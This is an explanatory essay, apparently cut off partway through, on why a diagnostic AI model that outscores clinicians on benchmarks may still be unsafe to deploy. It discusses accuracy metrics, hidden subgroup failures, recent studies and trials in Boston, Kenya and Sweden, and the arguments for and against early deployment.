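# Why a Diagnostic Model That Beats the Average Clinician Can Still Be Unsafe to Deploy

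## What it means for a model to beat the average clinician

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes information about a patient, such as symptoms, laboratory results or a scan, and returns a list of possible diseases or the probability of one disease. Some models do one narrow job, such as finding tumours on mammograms. Others are built on large language models, general-purpose systems trained on text, which can read a patient's notes and propose diagnoses across most of medicine. Researchers have worked on diagnostic programs since the 1950s. In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted argued in *Science* that developers should test them on difficult written cases. The clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which a doctor reasons through a puzzling case before learning the diagnosis, became the usual source of those cases.

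For decades, diagnostic programs did poorly on the cases used to test them. In 2026, *Science* published two studies in which systems built on large language models outscored the physicians who took the same tests. Whether a hospital could safely use such a system depends partly on what the scores measure and on who those physicians were.

### Measures of diagnostic performance

Suppose a model checks 1,000 patients for a disease that 100 of them have, and flags or clears each patient. The counts below are invented.

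| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Model clears the patient | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Aggregate accuracy is the share of all cases it gets right, counting every case equally, here 810 of 1,000, or 81%.

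A program that called every patient healthy would be 90% accurate on the same patients but would miss everyone with the disease, so accuracy should be reported with sensitivity and specificity. Prevalence also matters because it affects how likely a flagged patient is to have the disease. In the table, one in three flagged patients has it. If prevalence fell to 1% while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would flag 9 sick people and 198 healthy ones, so only about 4% of flagged patients would have the disease.

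Many models return a score instead of a yes or no, and flag patients whose score is above a threshold the user chooses. A lower threshold catches more patients with the disease but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients with a stated risk of 20% have the disease. Halving every risk estimate would ruin the model's calibration without changing its AUROC, and a doctor who relied on the halved estimates would send some ill people home.

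### Aggregate accuracy as a weighted sum

Any set of patients divides into subgroups, meaning patients with something in common, such as age, ethnicity, a variant of the disease, or the hospital that treated them. If the subgroups do not overlap and together cover everyone, aggregate accuracy is the sum of each subgroup's share of the cases times the accuracy within it:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

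Here w is a subgroup's share of the patients, a is the accuracy within it, and the shares add up to 1. In the table above, the sick make up 10% of the patients and the model is right on 90% of them, while the healthy make up 90% and it is right on 80% of them. Its overall accuracy is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.81.

A model's overall accuracy depends mostly on how it performs in large subgroups. Suppose clinicians are right about 80% of patients in every subgroup, while a model is right about 90% of patients in a subgroup that makes up 95% of the population and 40% of the remaining patients. The model's overall accuracy is 87.5%, so among 10,000 patients it makes 1,250 errors where the clinicians make 2,000. In the small subgroup, though, errors rise from 100 to 300. Even if the model were wrong about every patient in that subgroup, its overall accuracy would be 85.5% (0.95 × 0.9),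 which is still higher than the clinicians'.

The subgroup shares come from the test set and may differ at another hospital. Even if the model and its two accuracies stay the same, its lead disappears once the small subgroup reaches 20% of patients, and above that the clinicians are ahead.

In real comparisons, a model with a higher average can still do worse on individual cases. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the earlier of the two *Science* studies, compared OpenAI's o1-preview with the older GPT-4 on 70 of the journal's conference cases. The newer model named the exact or a very close diagnosis in 88.6% of them and the older one in 72.9%. The two performed identically on 48 cases and o1-preview did better on 17, but GPT-4 did better on the other 5. Five scattered cases are not evidence of systematic failure, meaning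 errors that recur on identifiable kinds of patient. To find out whether losses are systematic, a researcher has to know which patients they affect.

### Emergency patients in Boston

The result from Brodeur and colleagues that made the news came from real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported that the model scored 67% and physicians 55%, but the 55% was one doctor's score, and a second doctor scored 50%.

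This experiment tested o1, while the written cases used its preview version, o1-preview. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint of the study, describes the procedure in more detail. The researchers drew patients at random from a two-week period, including only those whom the emergency department had admitted to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit. For each patient, they took the text of the record at three points: triage, where a nurse decides how soon a doctor should see the patient; the emergency physician's assessment; and admission. The triage text contains only the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, and the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis.

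The model and two internal medicine attending physicians (fully trained senior doctors) each listed up to five possible diagnoses from this text alone. Two other attending physicians had already determined the true diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits. These two then graded each list from 0 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it. A list counted as correct if it scored 4 or 5, meaning it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close. The blinding worked well. When asked to guess the source, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

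The final paper covers 76 patients. The counts below follow from its percentages.

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

In the headline result, the model led one doctor by nine patients and the other by thirteen. Its lead over Physician 1 was largest at triage, where information is scarcest, but its lead over Physician 2 grew to fifteen patients at the emergency physician's assessment. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at these first two stages. By admission, the model led the better doctor by two patients, while the two doctors differed by seven. The grading was also fairly subjective, since the two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists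 before reconciling their differences.

A model's measured accuracy depends on what counts as correct, and several standards can be fair. On 143 conference cases, o1-preview put the right diagnosis first in 52%, included it somewhere in its list in 78.3%, and offered at least something helpful or very close in 97.9%. The emergency figures use a standard close to the second of these. A list of five possibilities that contains the right diagnosis is a good second opinion, but someone still has to choose among them.

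Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept. They point out that emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do at once, and diagnostic accuracy measures none of these. The model and the doctors both worked from text, without seeing or hearing the patient. Performance may also differ by diagnosis, patient characteristics or place of practice, but the study did not examine this, and 76 patients would be too few for most subgroups. Every patient was ill enough to be admitted, so the experiment cannot show how often the model would raise a false alarm about a person with nothing serious.

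The results of the written-case experiments were more mixed than the summary "outperformed physicians" suggests. On one set of teaching cases, the researchers counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor must consider even when they are unlikely. The median share that o1-preview included at triage was 92%, not significantly more than GPT-4 or the physicians included. On five cases about treatment decisions, o1-preview scored a median of 89%, against 34% for physicians with ordinary reference tools. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critical letter by allenlimd, objects that this 55-point gap cannot be clearly attributed to a better model. It calls the emergency experiment "well-engineered", and the smaller gap on real patients in that experiment does seem to be better evidence than the larger one on five vignettes.

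OpenAI released both models in late 2024. Current models are considerably stronger, so one would probably score above 67.1% on the same records. The limits of the study design would still apply to any model.

### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

The second study appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Microsoft's researchers wanted a test closer to the way doctors work, in which the diagnostician starts with little information and has to decide what to ask. The preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes how they turned 304 conference cases from 2017 to 2025 into interactive encounters. Each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a single final diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file acts as gatekeeper and releases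 a finding only on a specific request. If the published case has no result for a test, the gatekeeper generates a plausible one.

A second language model scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. A 4 or a 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that a diagnosis this close would leave the patient's treatment largely the same. This is stricter than the Boston standard in one respect, because the diagnostician gets one answer instead of five. In-house physicians checked a sample of the scores and mostly agreed with them.

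Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play five roles on an imaginary panel: keeping a ranked list of hypotheses, choosing tests, arguing against the leading hypothesis, tracking costs and checking for consistency. In the preprint, the standard panel raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 model only from 78.6% to 81.9%, but it cut the cost of tests per case from $7,850 to $4,735. In *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, the physician Yesil (2026) credits most of the performance to the underlying model.

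The 2026 version runs on GPT-5 and adds 325 emergency visits from the research database MIMIC-IV-ED, again only those that ended in admission. According to the abstract, as quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (ummid.com News Network, 2026), the system was right on 83.2% of the conference cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, and on 80.3% of the emergency cases, compared with 46.8%.

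The size of that advantage depends heavily on what the doctors could use. In the preprint, 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, 17 of them in primary care, averaged 19.9%, and the best of them reached 41%. They had a median of 12 years' experience. The researchers had barred them from using search engines and all other outside sources, partly because the answers to the published cases are online. On the basis of this comparison, King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the system was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that, for the *Science* paper, the researchers also tested doctors with textbooks and the internet. Those doctors scored 36%, against 22% for doctors without references, which reduced the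 advantage from nearly four times to a little over two for the same system on the same kind of case. The smaller ratio is the more relevant one because doctors ordinarily use reference books in practice.

The choice of cases matters as much. The journal selects its conference cases because they are difficult and instructive, and Nori and colleagues note that none of the patients in them is healthy or has a harmless complaint. They therefore could not measure a false-positive rate, and did not know whether the gains would carry over to everyday illness. A system that suggests a rare disease for every patient has an advantage on such cases but would be unhelpful, or even harmful, in a general practice. The emergency cases in the newer paper partly address this concern, because they are more ordinary. The doctors did better on them, yet the system still led by more than 33 points. However, these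 patients were all ill enough to be admitted.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft's next step is to test how well the tool can triage patients in the emergency waiting room at Beth Israel Deaconess.

### Four comparators

"Better than doctors" can refer to at least four different things, and the two studies bear on them unequally.

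"The average clinician" refers to the mean score of a group of doctors working alone. Microsoft's preprint comes closest to measuring this, and its system beat the best doctor as well as the mean. Brodeur and colleagues used two doctors at one hospital, so their study compares the model with two people more than with an average.

Specialists are harder to beat on cases within their specialty, and neither study compared the model with a relevant specialist on each case. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist rather than trying to finish the diagnosis alone. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that Microsoft's doctors were not specialists working together on difficult cases. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the fair comparison for such a system is an individual physician or a whole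 hospital team, but they leave the question open.

Care as actually delivered includes the first doctor, the referral, the repeat visit and the second look at a scan, as well as delays and lost results. These benchmarks can hardly show that a model is more accurate than this care, because their correct answers come from it. The correct diagnosis in a conference case is the one in the published report, and in Boston the graders took it from the patient's complete record. The studies can show that a model reaches the diagnosis sooner, or with fewer people and tests. That could matter a great deal to a patient who would otherwise wait for weeks, but little where the emergency team would have started the right treatment before anyone had named the disease. Comparing the model with the diagnoses that ward doctors make in routine work comes closer to testing it against care as delivered, and a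 trial that randomly assigns patients to care with or without the model comes closest.

For people who cannot reach a doctor at all, a model should be compared with no care. That standard is lower because the model only has to leave patients better off, but a wrong answer can still lead to harmful treatment or persuade someone to stop looking for a doctor. Nori and colleagues mention remote and under-resourced settings as places where their system might do the most good. But their scores come from a simulation in which every test the system orders returns a result. Even the lower-cost configuration, which scored 79.9%, ordered about $2,400 of tests and visits per case, which a clinic without a laboratory or scanner could not provide.

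## The case for deploying an imperfect diagnostic model

Advocates of early deployment point out that if a hospital decides not to use a model, its patients get existing care, with its missed strokes and late cancer diagnoses. They therefore want to compare the model with that care rather than with perfection, which no doctor achieves. Elizabeth Nolan Brown, writing in Reason in August 2026, took the Boston results as a sign that AI could help doctors with many kinds of diagnostic work and perhaps improve patients' outcomes, "if we let them". She was objecting to state restrictions on medical AI, such as those Nevada and Illinois have placed on its use in mental health care. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, write in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the main bottleneck in medical AI is "no longer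 better models" but getting the existing ones into use.

### The expected-harm rule

The position comes down to a rule: deploy the model if the expected harm per patient is lower with it than without it. Expected harm is the sum of the harms from each type of error, weighted by how likely each one is:

H = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Here p is the probability of one type of error, such as missing a heart attack or sending a healthy person for a biopsy, and h is the average harm from that error. Someone applying the rule calculates H for care with the model and for current care, then chooses the option with the lower H. A model that offers second opinions and a model that works alone are different forms of deployment, so each needs its own calculation.

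Suppose clinicians miss 20% of 10,000 sick patients and a model would miss 14%. The clinicians miss 2,000 people and the model would miss 1,400, so not using the model for these patients means 600 avoidable misses. If 10,000 such patients arrive every year, waiting three years for a better model means 1,800 avoidable misses. A later model that missed only 10% would prevent a further 400 misses a year, and would need four and a half years to make up for the wait. A hospital could also use the first model now and replace it when the better one arrives, which would result in fewer misses than either waiting for the better model or keeping the first one.

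The sum must also include false alarms. Suppose 90,000 healthy people come to the same clinics, and the model wrongly flags 4,500 more of them than the clinicians do. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, avoiding 600 misses offsets 6,000 false alarms, so the model is still the better choice. If a miss does only five times as much harm, avoiding 600 misses offsets only 3,000 false alarms, so the clinicians are better. The rule therefore can't be applied until someone has put a value on each kind of error.

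### The toll of diagnostic error

The harm from delaying deployment depends on how much harm diagnostic errors do now. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 795,000 people in the United States die or become permanently disabled each year because someone missed a dangerous disease or diagnosed it late (plausible range 598,000 to 1,023,000). About 371,000 of the 795,000 are deaths.

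The estimate adds up serious harms disease by disease. For stroke, multiplying about 952,000 cases a year by an error rate of 17.5% gives 166,000 missed or delayed diagnoses. An estimated 9.8% of all stroke patients, or about 94,000 people, come to serious harm from such an error. Repeating this for 14 other diseases, and using average error rates for the remaining vascular events, infections and cancers, gives 603,000 serious harms. Earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8% of serious harms to these three categories, so dividing by 0.758 extends the estimate to all diseases.

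On these figures, a patient with a dangerous vascular event, infection or cancer has about an 11% chance of a missed or late diagnosis. The rate ranges from 1.5% for heart attacks to 62.1% for spinal abscesses. Clinicians also have systematic failures, then, and an advocate of deployment can fairly ask critics to compare a model's weak spots with those failures.

Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, an editorial in the same journal, point out that every calculation behind the estimate relies on one average, 30.8%, for the share of diagnostic errors that lead to serious harm. That average comes from only 374 harms in five studies. Two of the studies asked doctors to recall an error, and doctors probably remember the ones that ended badly. Two others selected patient records that showed signs of trouble, which also favours harmful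 cases. The fifth relied on voluntary incident reports and probably understated the rate of harm. A patient can also die soon after an error without dying of it, so Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues prefer to say that errors "contributed to" the harm. They think a more conservative calculation by Newman-Toker and colleagues, which gives 549,000 serious harms, is closer to the truth, and they still regard the problem as large enough to demand action.

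Emergency physicians have criticised an earlier review of emergency departments by the same research group. Critics in ACEP Now traced its estimate of deaths to a single death in a Canadian study and calculated that a proper confidence interval would run from 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates* reports that ten emergency medicine organisations called several of the review's findings misleading or wrong. The 795,000 figure uses that review's error rates for stroke, sepsis and three other diseases, but takes its harm rate from the five studies the editorial criticises.

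Direct counts of diagnostic errors avoid the long multiplication but cover far fewer people. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found a diagnostic error in 52 of 347 patients, or 15%. Of those 52, 43 came to some harm and five to major harm.

Even a perfect estimate of the toll would only be an upper limit on the harm a model could prevent. Newman-Toker and colleagues say it is uncertain how many of the deaths and disabilities were preventable, and they left out harm from unnecessary tests and treatment, which a model might increase. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues list poor access to care and breakdowns in communication among the causes of error, and a more accurate list of diagnoses would fix neither. But a model could matter even if it prevented only a small share of the harm. Preventing 5% of the conservative estimate of 549,000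 would spare about 27,000 Americans a year from death or disability.

### Scarce doctors

The argument is stronger where doctors are few. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to call on (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*).

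Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. For those patients, the alternative to a model is a hurried clinician rather than no care at all. The model therefore has to improve on that clinician, and researchers can test whether it does.

Richer countries are short of particular specialists. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes this as hard to sustain in several countries because they have too few experienced breast radiologists. In those countries, a model only as accurate as current practice could still help patients by freeing radiologists for other work.

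### The parallel with driverless cars

The most complete calculation of the harm of waiting for a perfect machine concerns driverless cars. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares letting people buy driverless cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with holding them back until they are nearly perfect.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compared early and delayed introduction of self-driving cars in 500 scenarios, with different assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and how fast people would buy them. Early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them. In one example, cars that go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers, save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators hold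 them back until 2040, they save 580,000.

Part of the gain from deploying imperfect self-driving cars comes from replacing human drivers sooner, and this applies to medicine too. The rest comes from the software improving as the cars cover more miles. This applies less well to medicine, because a crash is obvious at once, whereas a missed cancer may be discovered a year later at another hospital, or never. A diagnostic model in use will improve only if someone finds out what happened to its patients and tells its developers.

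Kalra thought the right moment to put driverless cars on sale lay somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". She warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. (RAND disclosed that her spouse had co-founded a company developing driverless vehicles.) She and Groves also assumed in their model that cars had become 10% safer, and left open how anyone would establish that. With a diagnostic model, people disagree mostly about whether it is safer than current care.

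### AI decision support in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health has tested a language model in ordinary patient care. Its tool, AI Consult, runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while a clinical officer types notes. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can open, and a red pop-up signals a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician makes every decision. Njeri described a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but the tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, which turned out to be caused by a congenital defect.

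In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half it ran silently. Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits and had 108 physicians rate the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in diagnostic errors, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, was 6.9% to 24.2%. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits had a diagnostic error with the tool, compared with 35% without it.

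Much of the benefit came from getting clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, when Penda had trained its staff but was not yet pressing them to use it, diagnostic errors fell by only 6.4%, a change that was not statistically significant. Clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, coached its clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%.

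These numbers warrant caution. The raters agreed on which visits contained an error only a little more often than chance would predict. They were also grading written records, and a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes will improve the records more than the care. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were no better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

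The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, measured patient outcomes. The Gates Foundation funded it and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. An expert panel judged which patients had a treatment failure, such as death or unresolved symptoms, within 14 days.

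Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. NPR reported the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, which makes a large benefit unlikely.

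Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. They also rated 1,000 red alerts, judging 918 safe or mostly safe and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Of the 1,000 alerts, clinicians fully followed the advice in 195, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232.

Serious harm was too rare for the trial to compare its rates between the two groups. Fourteen patients died or went to hospital in the AI group and 17 in the control group, and independent reviewers attributed none of these cases to the tool. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the lack of a difference is not evidence that the two kinds of care are equally safe.

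An advocate can reply that a tool this cheap needs only a small benefit to be worth deploying. It cost four cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. GPT-4o is also far behind current models. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and peer review, so a similar tool might achieve more in a weaker clinic, although nobody has shown that in these trials.

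### AI in Swedish breast screening

The largest of these trials, MASAI, tested a model with a narrow job: helping radiologists read mammograms in Sweden's screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, at least one radiologist still read every scan, and the model selected which scans a second would also read. It also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

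Earlier results showed that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% while they found more cancers, but not whether single readers were missing cancers. One measure of this is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screen. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final figures for almost 106,000 women. The table adds the number of cancers found at screening, from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the result for extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hard to see, from Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

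| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Sensitivity in extremely dense breasts | 71.1% | 60% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one. The researchers set the non-inferiority margin in advance at a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper end fell just inside the margin. The data therefore make an increase of more than 18% unlikely but do not show a decrease. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per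 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Had interval cancers stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. If some of these extra cancers would never have made the woman ill, the benefit is smaller than it looks. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's expert panel thinks this is mostly not the case, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

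This is about as good as evidence for deployment gets. The researchers randomised the women, measured an outcome that matters to them, and found that the gain in sensitivity held across ages and breast densities, though not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The result applies to this way of dividing the work between a model and radiologists, and does not show that the model could read the scans alone.

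### The argument for AI without doctors

In both Kenya and Sweden, a clinician stayed in charge. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that this may soon no longer be the safest arrangement. They think that AI working alone could be ready for some clinical tasks by 2030, and that doctors who supervise it are likely to make it less accurate, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

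A doctor who can overrule a model will correct some of its errors but also change some of its right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model is right in 86 of 100 cases. If the doctor corrects four of its 14 errors but changes eight right answers to wrong ones, the final diagnoses contain 18 errors instead of 14. As the model gets more accurate, the doctor has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule by mistake.

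Emanuel and his co-authors cite an analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved on people's results where they had been better than the AI, but worsened the AI's results where it had been better. In a medical example from epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, while physicians using it scored 76%. One explanation is that people, especially experts, tend to distrust a machine's advice even after hearing that the machine is more accurate. Another is that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it.

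Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases and simulations, where someone has already gathered the information the model needs. This includes Microsoft's fourfold lead over doctors, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The essay exempts radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. One author runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The essay's proposed mechanism is still plausible, and it is a reason not to assume that human review is automatically safer. Whether review is worth keeping depends partly on which errors the doctor corrects. A doctor who introduces eight harmless errors and prevents one fatal mistake lowers accuracy but may still reduce expected harm.

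### Assumptions behind the rule

The expected-harm rule is hard to reject as stated, because few people would defend a policy they expected to harm more patients. But diagnostic benchmarks do not measure expected harm. People infer it from accuracy or from a count of misses, and concluding that a model should be deployed because it misses 14% of cases and clinicians miss 20% requires several further assumptions.

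The model has to be tested in conditions similar to those in which it will be used. If its miss rate rises by six percentage points with new patients, scanners or staff, while the clinicians' rate stays the same, it no longer avoids the 600 misses. The Boston emergency patients, for example, were all ill enough to be admitted, unlike many people in a waiting room.

The case for deployment assumes that the model's errors are, on average, as severe as the clinicians'. If the model's misses were on average 43% more harmful, its 1,400 misses would do as much damage as the clinicians' 2,000, and a count of misses would not show the difference in severity.

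Errors also have to be independent, meaning that one mistake does not make another more likely. Suppose a clinician who misses 20% of sick patients checks a model that misses 14%. If their errors are independent, both will miss 2.8% of sick patients, or 280 in 10,000. If their errors are correlated because the same patients are hard for both, that number could reach 1,400.

When a doctor misses something, a nurse may notice that the patient looks wrong, or a colleague may question the diagnosis the next morning. The calculation assumes that these people will catch a model's worst mistakes as often as they catch a doctor's. Penda's clinicians were free to ignore the tool's unsafe alerts, so the tool's safety record there is weak evidence that it would be safe in a clinic where nobody reviews its advice.

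Lastly, it must not matter who bears the errors. Expected harm is an average, so the rule gives the same score whether the 600 avoided misses are a benefit that all patients share or the net result of large gains for most and extra misses for a few.

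## The case that a better average does not establish safety

Because the expected-harm rule depends only on an average, critics of early deployment argue that a hospital must also know how a model's gains and losses are distributed, and that it cannot learn this from an overall score. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A model can make fewer errors than clinicians overall while making more errors than they do on one group of patients. (Mathematical)
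2. An overall score does not reveal whether a model does this. (Mathematical)
3. Some diagnostic models do this in practice. (Empirical)
4. Patients have a claim not to receive worse care than they get now, and larger gains for other people do not automatically cancel that claim. (Moral)
5. Therefore, a better overall score does not establish that a model is safe to deploy.

The conclusion is only that more evidence is needed, and the model may well be safe. Even someone who cares only about total harm has reason to accept this, because the size of each group and the harm from each miss vary between hospitals. Some critics go further and hold that a hospital should not use a model it knows will fail a group, however many other patients would gain. They need a stronger moral premise, that gains for the majority do not justify the loss to that group, and most of the philosophical dispute is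 about this premise.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose 10,000 patients have a dangerous disease, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. Group B might be an ethnic minority, the patients of one hospital or people with an unusual form of the disease. Clinicians miss the disease in 20% of the patients in each group.

| | Misses in A (9,000 patients) | Misses in B (1,000 patients) | Total misses |
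|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 1,800 (20%) | 200 (20%) | 2,000 |
| Model X | 1,260 (14%) | 140 (14%) | 1,400 |
| Model Y | 900 (10%) | 500 (50%) | 1,400 |

Both models miss 600 fewer patients than the clinicians, and a study that reported only overall sensitivity would report 86% for both. Model X improves uniformly, lowering the error rate in every group. Model Y prevents 900 misses in group A but adds 300 in group B, where it fails systematically.

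The same calculation works for any two groups. Let s be the small group's share of the patients, L the rise in its miss rate, and G the fall in the large group's miss rate. The overall miss rate changes by sL − (1 − s)G, so the average improves whenever

sL < (1 − s)G

For model Y, the left side is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The difference of 0.06 equals 600 fewer misses among 10,000 patients. With this gain in A, the average would get worse only if B's miss rate rose by more than 90 percentage points, but it can rise by at most 80 because the clinicians already miss 20% of patients in B. Even if the model missed every patient in B, it would miss 1,900 people in all, fewer than the clinicians.

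Failures in smaller groups are easier to overlook. If B made up 1% of the patients, a model could miss everyone in it and still have a lower overall miss rate by cutting the rate for the other 99% from 20% to 19%.

Even model X leaves some patients worse off. If its errors are independent of the clinicians' errors, X catches 1,720 patients whom the clinicians would have missed and misses 1,120 whom they would have caught. But nobody could have identified those 1,120 beforehand, and each patient's chance of a miss fell from 20% to 14% in both groups. Under model Y, a patient in B could have learned in advance that the chance of a miss would rise from 20% to 50%. Critics who accept X and reject Y have to explain why this difference matters so much.

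Even under the expected-harm rule, Y is worse than the clinicians if a miss in B is more than three times as harmful as a miss in A, because Y prevents three misses in A for every one it adds in B. The moral disagreement is clearest when misses in A and B are equally harmful.

### The average patient fallacy

*The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce models like Y. The title refers to a bias towards common presentations that weakens a model on rare but critical ones. Training adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its average error over the training cases, and common cases influence those adjustments more often. If rare cases make up a share π of the data, the paper puts their influence at no more than π/(1 − π) times that of the common cases. For a condition that makes up 1% of cases, the limit is 1/99.

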